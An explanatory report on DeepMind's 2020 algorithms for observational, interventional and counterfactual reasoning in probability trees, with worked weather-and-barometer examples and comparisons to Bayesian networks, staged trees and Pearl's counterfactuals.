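# Algorithms for causal and counterfactual reasoning in probability trees (DeepMind, 2020)

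## What is a probability tree, and how does it differ from a causal Bayesian network?

A probability tree is a diagram of a random process that unfolds step by step. Each node stands for a state the process can reach, and the branches leaving a node carry the probabilities of the next step. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath et al., 2020), from the AI company DeepMind, presents algorithms that use these trees to reason about cause and effect. It gives pseudo-code for each algorithm and comes with an online tutorial notebook of worked examples.

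The algorithms answer questions at three levels: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. Someone who sees a barometer's needle drop may ask how likely rain is now. This question is about an observation, and answering it means updating one's beliefs given the reading (conditioning). If they instead push the needle down by hand and ask how likely rain is, the question is about an intervention, and the push makes no difference to the weather. After a wet day with a low reading, they may ask a counterfactual question, such as whether it would still have rained had someone held the needle up. Records of past weather and readings are enough to answer the first question, but the other two need a model of what causes what.

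### The two network models

Most work on causality in computer science uses one of two models. One is the causal Bayesian network (CBN), a directed graph without cycles in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes. For example, if the weather W affects the barometer reading B, the graph is W → B, and the network specifies the probability of each kind of weather and the probability of each reading given the weather.

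A structural causal model (SCM) is more restrictive because all chance comes from background variables. Every modelled variable is a deterministic function of its causes and these background variables. In an SCM for the barometer, a hidden "fault" variable might be on a quarter of the time, and the reading would match the weather if and only if the fault is off. The weather and the fault together would then determine the reading. The difference between the two models matters mainly for counterfactuals.

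Causal Bayesian networks (CBNs) and structural causal models (SCMs) can both be written as probability trees. For three variables X, Y and Z, Genewein and colleagues draw the CBN as a tree in which each step randomly sets the value of one variable. In their tree for the SCM, the first step sets all the background variables together, and every later step has only one possible outcome.

### Nodes, transitions and paths

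Genewein and colleagues define a node as a triple (u, S, C), where u is a number that identifies the node, S is a list of statements such as "W = 0", and C is an ordered set of transitions. Each transition is a pair (p, m), where m is a child node and p is the probability of moving to it. The probabilities of a node's transitions add up to one. A node without transitions is a leaf, and the only node without a parent is the root. Because every transition contains the child node itself, the root contains the whole tree, which suits recursive algorithms.

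When the process enters a node, each variable listed there takes the value given. A path is a complete run from the root to a leaf (a "total realization" in the paper), and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. An event is a set of paths, so "B = 0" means all the paths that pass through a node containing that statement. The algorithms require every path to assign each variable a value exactly once.

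The order of the steps encodes causal order, so what is settled higher up can influence what comes below, but not the reverse. If a node lists two statements at once, neither variable causes the other. Causal order can differ from the order in which someone learns the facts. For example, an observer may read the barometer before looking out of the window. Ortega (2011) makes this point in *Bayesian Causal Induction*, using an early version of the example below.

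In his comment in *Reviews of The Art of Causal Conjecture*, the statistician Philip Dawid credits Christiaan Huygens with introducing the probability tree in 1676. Shafer (1996) built a theory of causality on it in *The Art of Causal Conjecture*, starting from the idea that "causes can be represented as steps in a probability tree" (preface). Ortega (2014) notes in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* that Shafer defined no interventions on trees, and supplies a general definition. Statisticians working on staged trees, a coloured variant, independently developed interventions on events.

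### One tree, two causal directions

Ortega's tutorial page *Measure-Theoretic Causality* contains a tree small enough to check by hand. Apart from one variable omitted here, it has three binary variables, W, B and θ. W is 0 for fine weather and 1 for rain, and B is 0 or 1 for the barometer reading that usually goes with each. The value of θ determines which of the two causes the other. When θ = 0 the weather affects the barometer, as in ordinary physics, and when θ = 1 the barometer affects the weather.

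The process first determines θ and then the cause, with probability 1/2 for each value at each step. It then determines the effect, which matches the cause with probability 3/4. The tree has fifteen nodes and eight paths.

| Path | θ | Cause | Effect | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | W = 0 | B = 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16 |
| 2 | 0 | W = 0 | B = 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
| 3 | 0 | W = 1 | B = 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
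| 4 | 0 | W = 1 | B = 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16 |
| 5 | 1 | B = 0 | W = 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16 |
| 6 | 1 | B = 0 | W = 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
| 7 | 1 | B = 1 | W = 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 |
| 8 | 1 | B = 1 | W = 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16 |

Weather and reading have the same joint probabilities in both halves of the table, so observation alone cannot reveal θ, but an experiment can.

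No single CBN over W and B reproduces this process. One arrow represents influence in only one direction, and two opposite arrows form a cycle, which the definition forbids. If someone forces W to 0, then in half of the cases the barometer follows the weather and reads 0 with probability 3/4. In the other half, the barometer's value was already set, so the probability stays at 1/2. The average is 5/8, which matches Ortega's table. By symmetry, forcing B to 0 also gives W = 0 a probability of 5/8 (computed here). Each intervention thus moves the other variable's probability away from 1/2. In a graph without cycles, at least one of the two variables has no chain of arrows leading to the other, so forcing it would leave the other's probability at 1/2.

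Causal Bayesian networks can also represent uncertainty about the causal direction if we use two of them, W → B and B → W, each with a probability of 1/2. We compute the answer in each network and take the weighted average, updating the weights as evidence comes in. When the weather is forced, this gives 5/8, the same answer as the tree.

Another reply is to add variables. Adding only θ, with arrows to W and B, does not help. Ortega points out that the link between W and B still lacks a fixed direction, so the enlarged diagram is not a causal acyclic graph, and the theory of such graphs has no rule for inference on it. Structural equations have the same problem, because θ would determine which equation belongs to the model, but inference can start only when all the equations are fixed. A larger graph, constructed for this report, does work. It has two copies of W and two of B, with an arrow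 from weather to barometer in one pair and from barometer to weather in the other, and θ selects which pair counts. This graph has no cycle, and forcing both copies of W to 0 again gives 5/8. However, the weather is now two variables, and an intervention on it must set both.

Genewein and colleagues answer that trees remove the need to reason over a collection of models, since "a single probability tree suffices". Herlau (2022), in *Active learning of causal probability trees*, applies this by attaching each rival causal hypothesis to the root of one large tree and using Bayes' theorem to choose between them. For the barometer, where θ expresses somebody's doubt about physics, the single tree is mostly just tidier than two weighted networks. The case for the tree is stronger where the switch is part of the world, as in Ortega's example of genes that regulate the relation between other genes.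 Something earlier may cause such a switch, and an experimenter may want to flip it. In a tree the switch is a variable like any other, whereas in a weighted pair of networks it is outside both.

θ produces context-specific dependence, meaning a causal relation that exists, or points a given way, only when another variable has a certain value. A CBN can represent some cases of this. For example, Varando, Leonelli and colleagues (2025), in *Staged Event Trees for Transparent Treatment Effect Estimation*, discuss a model of Australian spring rainfall in which rainfall is independent of a climate pattern in the Indian Ocean during El Niño and La Niña years, but not in neutral ones. A CBN can store that independence as equal rows in the probability table for rainfall, but its graph doesn't show it. Shenvi and Smith (2020) observe this about such independences in general in *Constructing a Chain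 Event Graph from a Staged Tree*. A CBN can't represent a reversal of causal direction in the same way, because changing the table entries doesn't change the direction of the arrows in the graph.

### Size and running time

All the algorithms except negation, which takes constant time, go down the tree once and come back up, so their running time grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes. But a full tree over n binary variables has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, which is 2,047 for ten variables and 2,097,151 for twenty. A CBN over twenty binary variables needs at most 80 probabilities if no variable has more than two direct causes, because each variable then needs at most four. These figures were calculated for this report.

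Exact inference on Bayesian networks is NP-hard in the worst case, so compact storage does not guarantee fast answers. But an algorithm can exploit the independencies that a network's missing arrows represent. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the CBN is more compact where both models can represent a process. They also say that their algorithms don't use the independencies in a tree, and that doing so "could dramatically reduce the computational complexity". Their definition of a node does not record whether two nodes have the same probabilities for the next step. If each of twenty variables depends only on the one before it, the tree repeats the same few probabilities hundreds of thousands of times.

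One advantage of a probability tree is that a modeller can leave out branches that can never occur. *stCEG* (2025), which presents a software package for event trees over geographical areas, gives this as a way to reduce the size of the model. A process with many dead ends may have a small tree, but a tree for twenty symptoms that can occur in any combination will still be large.

### Staged trees and chain event graphs

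Statisticians have worked on this repetition since 2008, when Smith and Anderson introduced the staged tree and a related model. A staged tree is a probability tree whose nodes are coloured to show which ones have the same probabilities for the next step. Nodes of the same colour form a stage. The colours add information that a bare tree lacks, although Genewein and colleagues treat "staged tree" as another name for a probability tree. According to *Graphical Models Induced by Irreversible Event Accumulation on Trees* (2026), the stages, rather than the shape alone, determine which variables are independent in a general event tree.

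Colouring reduces the number of separate probabilities but not the number of nodes. In the chain of twenty variables, 39 stages cover more than a million branching points. Merging nodes shrinks the diagram itself and produces a chain event graph. Shenvi and Smith describe an algorithm that merges the leaves into a single end point, then works backwards, merging nodes when everything after them is identical in structure and colour. They prove that this loses no information, since one can recover the staged tree from the graph. For the chain, merging reduces 2,097,151 nodes to 40 (the figures for the chain were computed for this report). *Structural Learning of Simple Staged Trees* (2022) contains a less extreme example with four binary variables, where fifteen inner nodes become eight.

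The weather tree hardly benefits, because the saving comes from independence and this example has little. Its eight leaves merge into one, but all seven inner nodes remain because no two have the same labelled future (computed for this report).

Finding the stages from data is hard. Leonelli and Varando (2022), in *Highly Efficient Structural Learning of Sparse Staged Trees*, cite 3,781,503 acyclic graphs over six binary variables, against about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ staged trees. In their simulations, the standard search, which starts from the full tree, became infeasible beyond ten variables. They reached twenty by first learning a Bayesian network with few parents per variable, which kept the tree manageable, then converting it into a staged tree and merging stages. Shoaib, Riccomagno and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Staged Event Tree Models via Hierarchical Clustering on the Simplex*, group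 nodes by the distance between their estimated probabilities. Their best variant matched the standard search with much less computation, but it still starts by building the full tree.

Much of this recent work uses trees that, unlike the weather tree, settle the variables in the same order on every branch. Shoaib and colleagues do this, as do Varando and colleagues. Cremaschi, Leonelli and Varando (2025), in *Bayesian Causal Effect Estimation for Categorical Data using Staged Tree Models*, place background characteristics first, then treatment, then outcome. They compute the effect of an intervention by making one treatment certain and leaving the other probabilities unchanged. A fixed order suits medical data, where treatment precedes outcome. A dependence can still vary in strength or vanish from one context to another, but W cannot come before B on one branch and after it on another. Shenvi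 and Smith's merging algorithm does not require a fixed order, but it takes the stages as given.

Logic offers another compact way to represent probability trees. Vennekens, Denecker and Bruynooghe (2009) note in *CP-logic* that Shafer had already acknowledged in his book how quickly drawn trees become unwieldy. They instead write causal laws that generate the trees. In their example, John always throws a rock at a window, Mary does so half the time, and each rock has its own chance of breaking the glass. Four short laws describe this story. They allow a tree in which Mary acts first and one in which John does, and the window breaks with probability 0.76 in both.

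The 2020 algorithms would themselves need to change to run on a merged graph. They identify an event by the nodes at which it becomes true or false, but a merged node can lie on some paths where the event has happened and on others where it has not. Genewein and colleagues leave using independencies to future work.

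## How do the algorithms find an event, condition on it and bring it about?

To condition on an event or force it to happen, a program must first find the nodes in the tree where the event becomes true or false. Genewein and colleagues call the smallest set of nodes that determines whether the event occurs a min-cut, and split it into a true set and a false set. The event occurs on every path through a true node and on no path through a false node. Every path meets the min-cut exactly once, so the probability of the event is the sum of the probabilities of reaching its true nodes. The figures below for the weather and barometer tree are this report's own calculations unless credited to a source.

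### Min-cuts and critical nodes

The function PROP finds the min-cut of a simple statement such as W = 0. Starting at the root, it checks whether the node lists a value for W. If so, PROP puts the node in the true set when the value is 0 and in the false set otherwise, and searches no further down that branch. If not, PROP calls itself on each child and pools the results. When the pooled nodes are all in the true set or all in the false set, PROP replaces them with their parent, because whether the event occurs was already certain there.

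When θ = 0, the weather comes straight after θ, so PROP stops there. When θ = 1, the barometer comes first, so PROP has to go down to the leaves.

| Min-cut of W = 0 | Where θ = 0 | Where θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True nodes | W = 0 (1/4) | W = 0 after B = 0 (3/16); W = 0 after B = 1 (1/16) |
| False nodes | W = 1 (1/4) | W = 1 after B = 0 (1/16); W = 1 after B = 1 (3/16) |
| Critical nodes | θ = 0 | B = 0; B = 1 |

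The probabilities of the three true nodes add up to 1/2, the probability of fine weather. The critical nodes are the parents of the false nodes. At each of them the next step can rule the event out, so someone who wants to guarantee fine weather has to intervene there. Ortega's tutorial page *Measure-Theoretic Causality* calls these nodes "critical bifurcations", where at least one branch leads only to paths outside the event and at least one other branch still allows it.

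PROP ignores the probabilities and uses only the tree's shape and labels. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a variable X whose values 0 and 1 both have probability zero. The min-cut of "X is not 2" still lists the nodes for both values as true, because either one would make the statement true if it occurred.

### Combining events

NEG finds the min-cut of "not A" by swapping the true and false sets of A. AND walks down the tree and keeps track of which of its two events have already come true. It stops at the first node that rules out either event and puts it in the false set, or at the node where the second event comes true and puts it in the true set. For "W = 0 and B = 0", the true nodes are the ends of paths 1 and 5, which gives a probability of 3/8. Because "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)", OR negates both events, calls AND and negates the result. "W = 0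 or B = 0" has probability 5/8. For "W = 0 or W = 1", parents replace their children all the way up the tree, so the true set contains only the root.

PREC handles statements about order, such as "W = 0 precedes B = 0". It searches down the tree for a node where W = 0 becomes true before B has a value. From there it continues until B takes a value, and the statement is true if that value is 0. Only path 1 qualifies, with probability 3/16. Path 5 has the same weather and barometer reading, but it doesn't qualify because B takes its value before W.

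No combination of "and", "or" and "not" applied to statements about W and B can separate these two paths, because W and B have the same values on both. The formula "θ = 0 and W = 0 and B = 0" singles out path 1, but only because θ happens to indicate the order in this tree, which someone has to look at the tree to know.

Precedence is weaker than causation, though Genewein and colleagues call it a causal relation. If the barometer were broken and matched the weather only half the time, the weather would have no influence on it, yet "W = 0 precedes B = 0" would still have probability 1/8. A similar problem arises in the two trees that Vennekens and colleagues draw for their rock-throwing story. Both trees obey the same causal laws, but "Mary throws before John throws" has probability 1/2 in the tree where Mary acts first and zero in the other (computed here). A modeller who uses PREC must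 therefore make sure that the order of the steps is meaningful.

### Conditioning with SEE

SEE updates the tree's probabilities given that an event occurred. It goes down to the min-cut, where each true node returns its probability and each false node returns zero. On the way back up, each node adds up the values its children returned, divides each value by the total to get the new branch probabilities, and passes the total to its parent.

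Conditioning on fine weather (W = 0) gives the θ = 0 node 1/4 from its fine-weather branch and zero from its rain branch. Fine weather becomes certain there, and the node passes 1/4 up to the root. Where θ = 1, the B = 0 node passes up 3/16 and the B = 1 node passes up 1/16. Normalizing these at their parent changes the branch probabilities from 1/2 each to 3/4 and 1/4, so fine weather is evidence about the barometer reading even though the reading came first. The root receives 1/4 from each side, so both values of θ keep probability 1/2.

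### Intervening with DO

DO changes the tree so that the event is certain to happen. It also goes down to the min-cut, but it changes probabilities only at the critical nodes, leaving those above them as they were. At each critical node, it removes the branches into the false set and scales up the probabilities of the remaining branches so they sum to one.

Forcing W = 0 makes fine weather certain at the θ = 0 node and, where θ = 1, after each barometer reading. Ortega's page gives the resulting probabilities for both operations.

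| Path | θ | W | B | Original | After seeing W = 0 | After doing W = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The probabilities of the other four paths drop to zero in both cases. Adding the probabilities of paths 1 and 5 gives B = 0 a probability of 3/4 after seeing fine weather and 5/8 after forcing it. The difference comes entirely from the half of the tree where the barometer affects the weather.

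### The order of seeing and doing

When an experimenter forces W = 0, the barometer reads 0 with probability 5/8. Path 1, where θ = 0, contributes 3/8 to that total, so reading B = 0 raises the probability of θ = 0 to (3/8)/(5/8) = 3/5. Reading B = 1 would lower it to 1/3.

If the experimenter reverses the order, observing B = 0 and then forcing W = 0, she learns nothing about θ. The probability of θ = 0 stays at 1/2 after the first step because observation alone cannot reveal θ. It stays there after the second because forcing W = 0 changes only nodes below θ.

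Genewein and colleagues give an example where the order matters, using a different tree in which Y affects Z when X = 0 and Z affects Y when X = 1. Setting Y = 1 and then observing Z = 0 gives X = 0 a probability of 5/8, while observing Z = 0 and then setting Y = 1 gives it a probability of 3/5. They don't know in general when an observation and an intervention can be swapped without changing the result.

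### Forcing an event instead of a variable

In a CBN, an intervention usually sets a chosen variable to a chosen value. DO accepts any event that the min-cut functions can describe, so an intervention can do different things in different circumstances. For example, whether "W equals B" holds depends on the last step of every path, so the critical nodes are the four nodes just before the leaves. DO sets the barometer to match the weather where θ = 0, and the weather to match the barometer where θ = 1. Afterwards, W and B are each still 0 or 1 with equal probability, but they always agree.

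One intervention can also involve several steps on the same path. Ortega's version of the tree adds a variable U that is 0 only when θ = 0 and W = 0. To force U = 0, DO has to set θ to 0 at the root and W to 0 at the next node. Ortega compares this to a driver's decision to turn left, which leads the driver to turn the wheel and press the brake.

When several branches at a critical node are compatible with the event, DO keeps their relative proportions. For example, if the weather is fine, cloudy or rainy with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, ruling out rain raises the probability of fine weather to 2/3 and of cloud to 1/3. Ortega calls this the minimal change to the model in terms of information. It is a reasonable default, but a real method of preventing rain might produce only cloud. The modeller would have to represent that method as a separate step in the tree.

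The event "W = 0 or B = 0" presents a similar difficulty. DO leaves the cause to chance and sets the effect to 0 only if the cause comes out as 1. Fine weather then has probability 11/16. Forcing fine weather every time would also guarantee the event, but it would raise that probability to 1 and involve no intervention on the barometer. Genewein and colleagues write that their algorithm can find the "necessary manipulations" for an event, but in this example the manipulations it finds are sufficient, not necessary. DO also ignores whether anyone can carry them out, and some of them require changing the weather, which few people can do.

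### Who first defined interventions on events?

Genewein and colleagues credit event interventions to both Ortega's general definition and independent work on staged trees by Christiane Görgen and Jim Smith in 2016 and by Görgen alone in 2017. The staged-tree work represents a tree as a polynomial. Each branch has a symbol, each path is the product of its branches' symbols, and the polynomial is the sum of these products. Differentiating with respect to one branch's symbol keeps only the paths through that branch and removes its probability from their products, as if that step had been certain.

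This account starts too late, because Peter Thwaites and Jim Smith presented "Evaluating causal effects using Chain Event Graphs" at a workshop in Prague in 2006. With Eva Riccomagno, they published "Causal analysis with Chain Event Graphs" in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2010. *A Separation Theorem for Chain Event Graphs* (2015) lists both papers in its references. *The causal manipulation of chain event graphs* (2007) appeared between them. *Propagation using Chain Event Graphs* (2012) cites work by Riccomagno and Smith on the geometry of "causal probability trees". In 2011, Ortega combined Shafer's trees with the interventions of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal networks.

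The 2020 paper cites that talk but none of the earlier chain event graph papers. Causal manipulation of tree-based models goes back at least eight years before Ortega's general definition of 2014. The credit could still be right for the narrower case of interventions on arbitrary events, including those that require different actions on different branches. Later researchers have brought the two literatures together, and *Causal chain event graphs for remedial maintenance* (2022) cites both the DeepMind algorithms and the work of Thwaites and colleagues.

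CP-logic, which the DeepMind paper doesn't cite either, has a weaker claim to priority on this point. By 2009 Vennekens and colleagues had developed a formal language for Shafer's trees, but their stated aims were to represent causal laws and explain the meaning of probabilistic logic programs.

### Running the algorithms

The paper's tutorial notebook, *Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, is in DeepMind's public research repository and runs in Google Colab. *Measure-Theoretic Causality* describes it as a tutorial containing a "causal reasoning engine".

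Programmers can test a new version of the algorithms on the weather tree. A reader's Python version on the website *marginalia* fails this test twice. Its DO function leaves the old probability on the branches it should remove, so rain is still as likely as fine weather at the θ = 0 node after "forcing" W = 0. Its precedence function finds the cause and then searches for the cause again instead of the effect, so it gives "W = 0 precedes B = 0" a probability of zero instead of 3/16.

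### Events with probability zero

SEE and DO both divide by the total probability of the branches that remain. When that total is zero, Genewein and colleagues instead give each remaining branch the same probability. They call this choice arbitrary and say they made it for simplicity.

The rule can make an answer depend on how someone drew the tree. Suppose a model gives fine weather probability 1 and rain, snow and hail probability 0. If all four are branches of one node, conditioning on "not fine" gives rain, snow and hail 1/3 each, so snow and hail together have 2/3. If snow and hail instead share one branch that divides later, together they have 1/2 (both totals computed for this report).

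The same rule creates an exception to another of the paper's claims, that interventions commute with each other and so do observations. Forcing W = 0 and then W = 1 makes rain certain, because rain is the only remaining branch and the rule gives it all the probability. The opposite order makes fine weather certain. This makes sense for interventions, since the later action undoes the earlier one, but it is odd for observations, because SEE accepts two contradictory observations and lets the later one override the earlier.

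As an alternative, Genewein and colleagues suggest replacing zero probabilities with vanishingly small ones. If rain had probability ε and snow ε², conditioning on "rain or snow" would make rain almost certain as ε shrinks. The modeller would have to specify which seemingly impossible outcome is more likely, but the result would no longer depend on how the tree is drawn.

### Infinite trees

The paper presents the algorithms for finite trees and says they also work unchanged on trees with countably many nodes, provided every path gives each variable a value. That claim is true when each node has finitely many branches. König's lemma then guarantees that each variable gets its value within some fixed number of steps on every path, so the search ends. But if a single step can produce any whole number, the node has infinitely many branches and the loop over its children never finishes.

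The condition on paths also excludes some simple processes. If someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, the number of tosses has no value on the path where it lands tails forever. That path has probability zero, but PROP doesn't use probabilities and would follow it without end. A continuous quantity such as temperature would require a tree with uncountably many nodes, and such trees need what Genewein and colleagues call "fundamentally different techniques".

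### No counterpart of the do-calculus

DO can compute the effect of an intervention once the whole tree is known, including its probabilities. Researchers often have only records of what happened without any intervention, and the problem of determining whether these are enough to estimate an effect is called identification. For causal networks, Pearl's do-calculus provides rules for rewriting an expression about interventions, sometimes until only observable probabilities remain. Genewein and colleagues leave such rules for trees to future work.

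In the weather tree, the effect of forcing W = 0 on B is not identifiable from past records of W and B. Let t be the probability that θ = 0. Forcing W = 0 gives B = 0 a probability of 3t/4 + (1 − t)/2, or 1/2 + t/4, which can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4 because t cannot be determined from the records. SEE and DO give no indication of this problem. They return 5/8 for a tree with t = 1/2 and 3/4 for one with t = 1, though both trees fit the records equally well.

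An earlier paper by Thwaites, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2013, covers causal identifiability via chain event graphs, a related model.

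## How is a counterfactual computed, and does the answer agree with Pearl's?

Suppose a day was rainy and the barometer read 1. How probable would that reading have been if the weather had been fine? Running SEE on the facts and then DO on the supposition doesn't always give the right answer. For example, if the only known fact is the barometer reading, B = 1, SEE makes that reading certain on the fine-weather branches too, and it stays certain after DO sets the weather to fine. The figures and small examples below are this report's own unless a source is named.

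### The algorithm

Genewein and colleagues' algorithm, CF, first conditions the original tree on the facts, then forces the supposition on the updated tree. It keeps the updated probabilities above the supposition's min-cut, so what was learned there from the facts still holds, and restores the original probabilities below it. Variables below the min-cut get new copies, which the paper marks with an asterisk, so B* can be 0 even though B was 1.

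Suppose the facts are W = 1 and B = 1, and the question is how probable B = 1 would be if W had been 0. Only paths 4 and 8 fit the facts, and they are equally probable, so each value of θ keeps probability 1/2. Where θ = 0, the weather comes first and the reading lies below the min-cut, so CF makes the reading uncertain again, and B = 1 has probability 1/4 after fine weather (W = 0). Where θ = 1, the reading came first and stays at 1. The counterfactual probability of B = 1 is the average of 1/4 and 1, which is 5/8.

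| Question about B = 1 | Share from θ = 0 | Share from θ = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing W = 0 | 1/2 × 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After forcing W = 0 | 1/2 × 1/4 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Had W been 0, given W = 1 and B = 1 | 1/2 × 1/4 | 1/2 × 1 | 5/8 |

The first two totals follow from Ortega's tables in *Measure-Theoretic Causality*.

### The correction of November 2020

In the first version of the paper (23 October 2020), CF forced the supposition on the original tree. An example from Judea Pearl, whom the paper thanks, exposed this error, and in the second version (12 November) CF forces the supposition on the tree updated by the facts. Both versions give 5/8 for the barometer, because forcing W = 0 leaves only one branch at each critical node.

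The two versions give different answers in an example with a three-way branch, which is not Pearl's. X is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the question is what X would have been had it not been 2. If X was in fact 1, it was already not 2, so the answer should be 1. Version 2 keeps X = 1, but Version 1 ignores the observed value, removes X = 2 from the original branches and gives X = 0 a probability of 2/3.

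Version 2 does worse if X was in fact 2. X = 0 and X = 1 then both have probability zero in the updated tree, so the rule for zero totals gives them 1/2 each. Version 1 gave them 2/3 and 1/3, which matches their original odds. In version 2, the rule for zero totals, which the paper calls arbitrary, decides the answer whenever the facts rule out the supposition and more than one branch would satisfy it.

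The paper's suggestion of using vanishingly small probabilities could fix this. Suppose conditioning multiplies the weights of excluded branches by a tiny factor ε instead of setting them to zero. After observing X = 2, the branches for 0, 1 and 2 have weights ε/2, ε/4 and 1/4. Removing the branch for 2 and renormalizing gives X = 0 probability 2/3 and X = 1 probability 1/3. If we observe X = 1 instead, the same procedure leaves X = 1 almost certain.

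### Pearl's three steps and the twin network

Pearl defines counterfactuals on SCMs. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2023) sets out his procedure in three steps. Abduction updates the probabilities of the background variables given the evidence. Action replaces the equation for the variable in the supposition with its supposed value. Prediction then computes the other variables.

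In the paper's example, it is spring or summer with probability 0.5. In those seasons, a sprinkler is on with probability 0.7 and it rains with probability 0.1. In autumn and winter, the sprinkler stays off and it rains with probability 0.6. Either the sprinkler or rain makes the road slippery. Suppose the sprinkler is on and the road is slippery. The counterfactual is the probability that the road would have been slippery if the sprinkler had been off. Since the sprinkler is on, it must be spring or summer, and without the sprinkler only rain could have made the road slippery, so the answer is 0.1.

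Abduction requires storing a joint distribution over the background variables. Alexander Balke and Pearl introduced the twin network in 1994 to avoid this. It has two copies of each modelled variable, one for the actual world and one for the supposed world, and both depend on the same background variables. To answer a counterfactual question, one removes the arrows into the supposed-world copy of the variable being changed and fixes that copy's value, as *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes. One then enters the evidence on the actual-world copies and computes the answer by ordinary inference.

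Genewein and colleagues write that their probabilities and those of the twin network "coincide when applicable". They do coincide if the tree settles all the background variables first and the supposition sets a modelled variable to a value. The background variables then lie above the min-cut, so CF updates their probabilities and keeps the updated values, as abduction does. These variables determine everything below the cut, so restoring the original probabilities there changes nothing.

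### When chance enters later

A probability tree doesn't have to resolve chance events first, and the weather tree doesn't. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) shows why this matters with an example. Bob goes to a party with probability 0.9 if Ann goes, and stays away with probability 0.9 if she doesn't. Both stayed away. Would Bob have gone if Ann had? If he misses parties that Ann attends because he is sometimes ill or busy, the answer is 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and when angry he always does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%, because their shared absence proves that he wasn't angry.

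Both stories fit the same causal Bayesian network, so the network can't determine the answer. A probability tree can represent either story. A tree where Ann's attendance comes first, followed by Bob's, gives 90%, while a tree where Bob's mood comes first gives 100%.

The barometer's answer is just as sensitive. Suppose the tree first determines whether the hidden fault from the SCM example is on. This fault causes every mismatch between weather and reading, so W = 1 and B = 1 imply that it was off. Where θ = 0, fine weather would then certainly have produced a reading of 0, so the overall probability of B = 1 falls from 5/8 to 1/2.

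Other mechanisms give other answers. Where θ = 0, let r be the probability that the barometer is in a state that makes it read 1 whatever the weather. Since it reads 1 in fine weather with probability 1/4, r can be anything from 0 to 1/4. It reads 1 in rain with probability 3/4, so given that reading, the chance of that state is r/(3/4), which ranges from 0 to 1/3. Averaging this with the other half of the tree gives a range from 1/2 to 2/3. The tree's 5/8 is the answer when separate, independent background variables determine the reading in fine weather and the reading in rain.

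Balke and Pearl observe that deciding which facts a supposition should undo requires a model of what persists, and that ordinary Bayesian networks lack one. In a probability tree, the order of the steps provides that model. Genewein and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives "fine-grained control over the assumptions". It can also make the tree bigger. Adding the fault at the top of the weather tree increases its size from 15 nodes to 31.

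### The coin that is tossed again

The order of steps also matters when neither step influences the other. Suppose someone declines to bet on heads, a fair coin then lands heads, and we ask whether they would have won had they bet. If the bet comes before the coin toss in the tree, the toss lies below the min-cut and CF resamples it, so the probability of winning is 1/2. In an SCM, the coin is a background variable and stays at heads, so the probability is 1. Wolfgang Schwarz works through this case in the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*.

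Philosophers know this case as Morgenbesser's coin. Goodsell (2021) recounts in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* that Sidney Morgenbesser found it obvious that the person would have won. Michael Slote, who reported the case in 1978, had a theory that implied otherwise and replied that the coin might have come up differently. Most philosophers side with Morgenbesser, though Slote's view still has defenders.

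Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, adds a traveller who narrowly misses a plane that then crashes through unforeseeable chance events. The relieved traveller says, "If I had caught that plane, I would probably be dead." If the crash had a prior probability of one in a million and the tree settles boarding before the crash, CF gives the traveller a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which makes the relief hard to understand. Ahmed, in *Out of the Closet*, explains that such cases seem to refute the suppositional theory of counterfactuals, which says, roughly, that confidence in a counterfactual should match the probability its consequent had beforehand, given the antecedent. CF treats everything below the min-cut in much the same way.

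Slote's answer of 1/2 is correct if the dealer tosses a silver coin when someone bets and a copper coin when they don't, because the copper coin landing heads is no evidence of how the silver coin would have landed. The tree has the same shape and probabilities as before, since it doesn't record whether the two tosses involve the same coin. A modeller who wants the toss to land the same way whether or not someone bets must place it above the bet in the tree.

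With a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, three ways to draw the tree give three answers.

| Order of steps | Probability of winning, had the person bet on heads |
|---|---|
| Coin, then bet | 1 |
| Bet, then coin | 9/10 |
| Bet and coin in one step | 1/2 |

The last answer comes from the zero-total rule, because the facts exclude both outcomes that include a bet. All three trees give the same answers about seeing or forcing either variable, so the modeller can't use those answers to choose between the trees.

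### Suppositions that are already true

If it actually rained and the barometer read 1, then supposing that it rained should change nothing. Every SCM gives B = 1 a probability of 1, but CF gives 7/8. Where θ = 0, the reading lies below the min-cut, so CF draws it again and gets 1 with probability 3/4. Where θ = 1, the reading stays at 1.

Supposing "W = 0 or W = 1" erases everything learned from the facts, even though the supposition must be true. Its min-cut is the root, so CF resets the entire tree and the probability of B = 1 drops to 1/2.

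These results are harder to defend than the coin result. Some philosophers accept CF's answer in the coin case, but here CF contradicts an observed outcome even though the circumstances haven't changed. A simple safeguard would be to reset only the paths on which the supposition doesn't already hold.

### Can evidence settle the answer?

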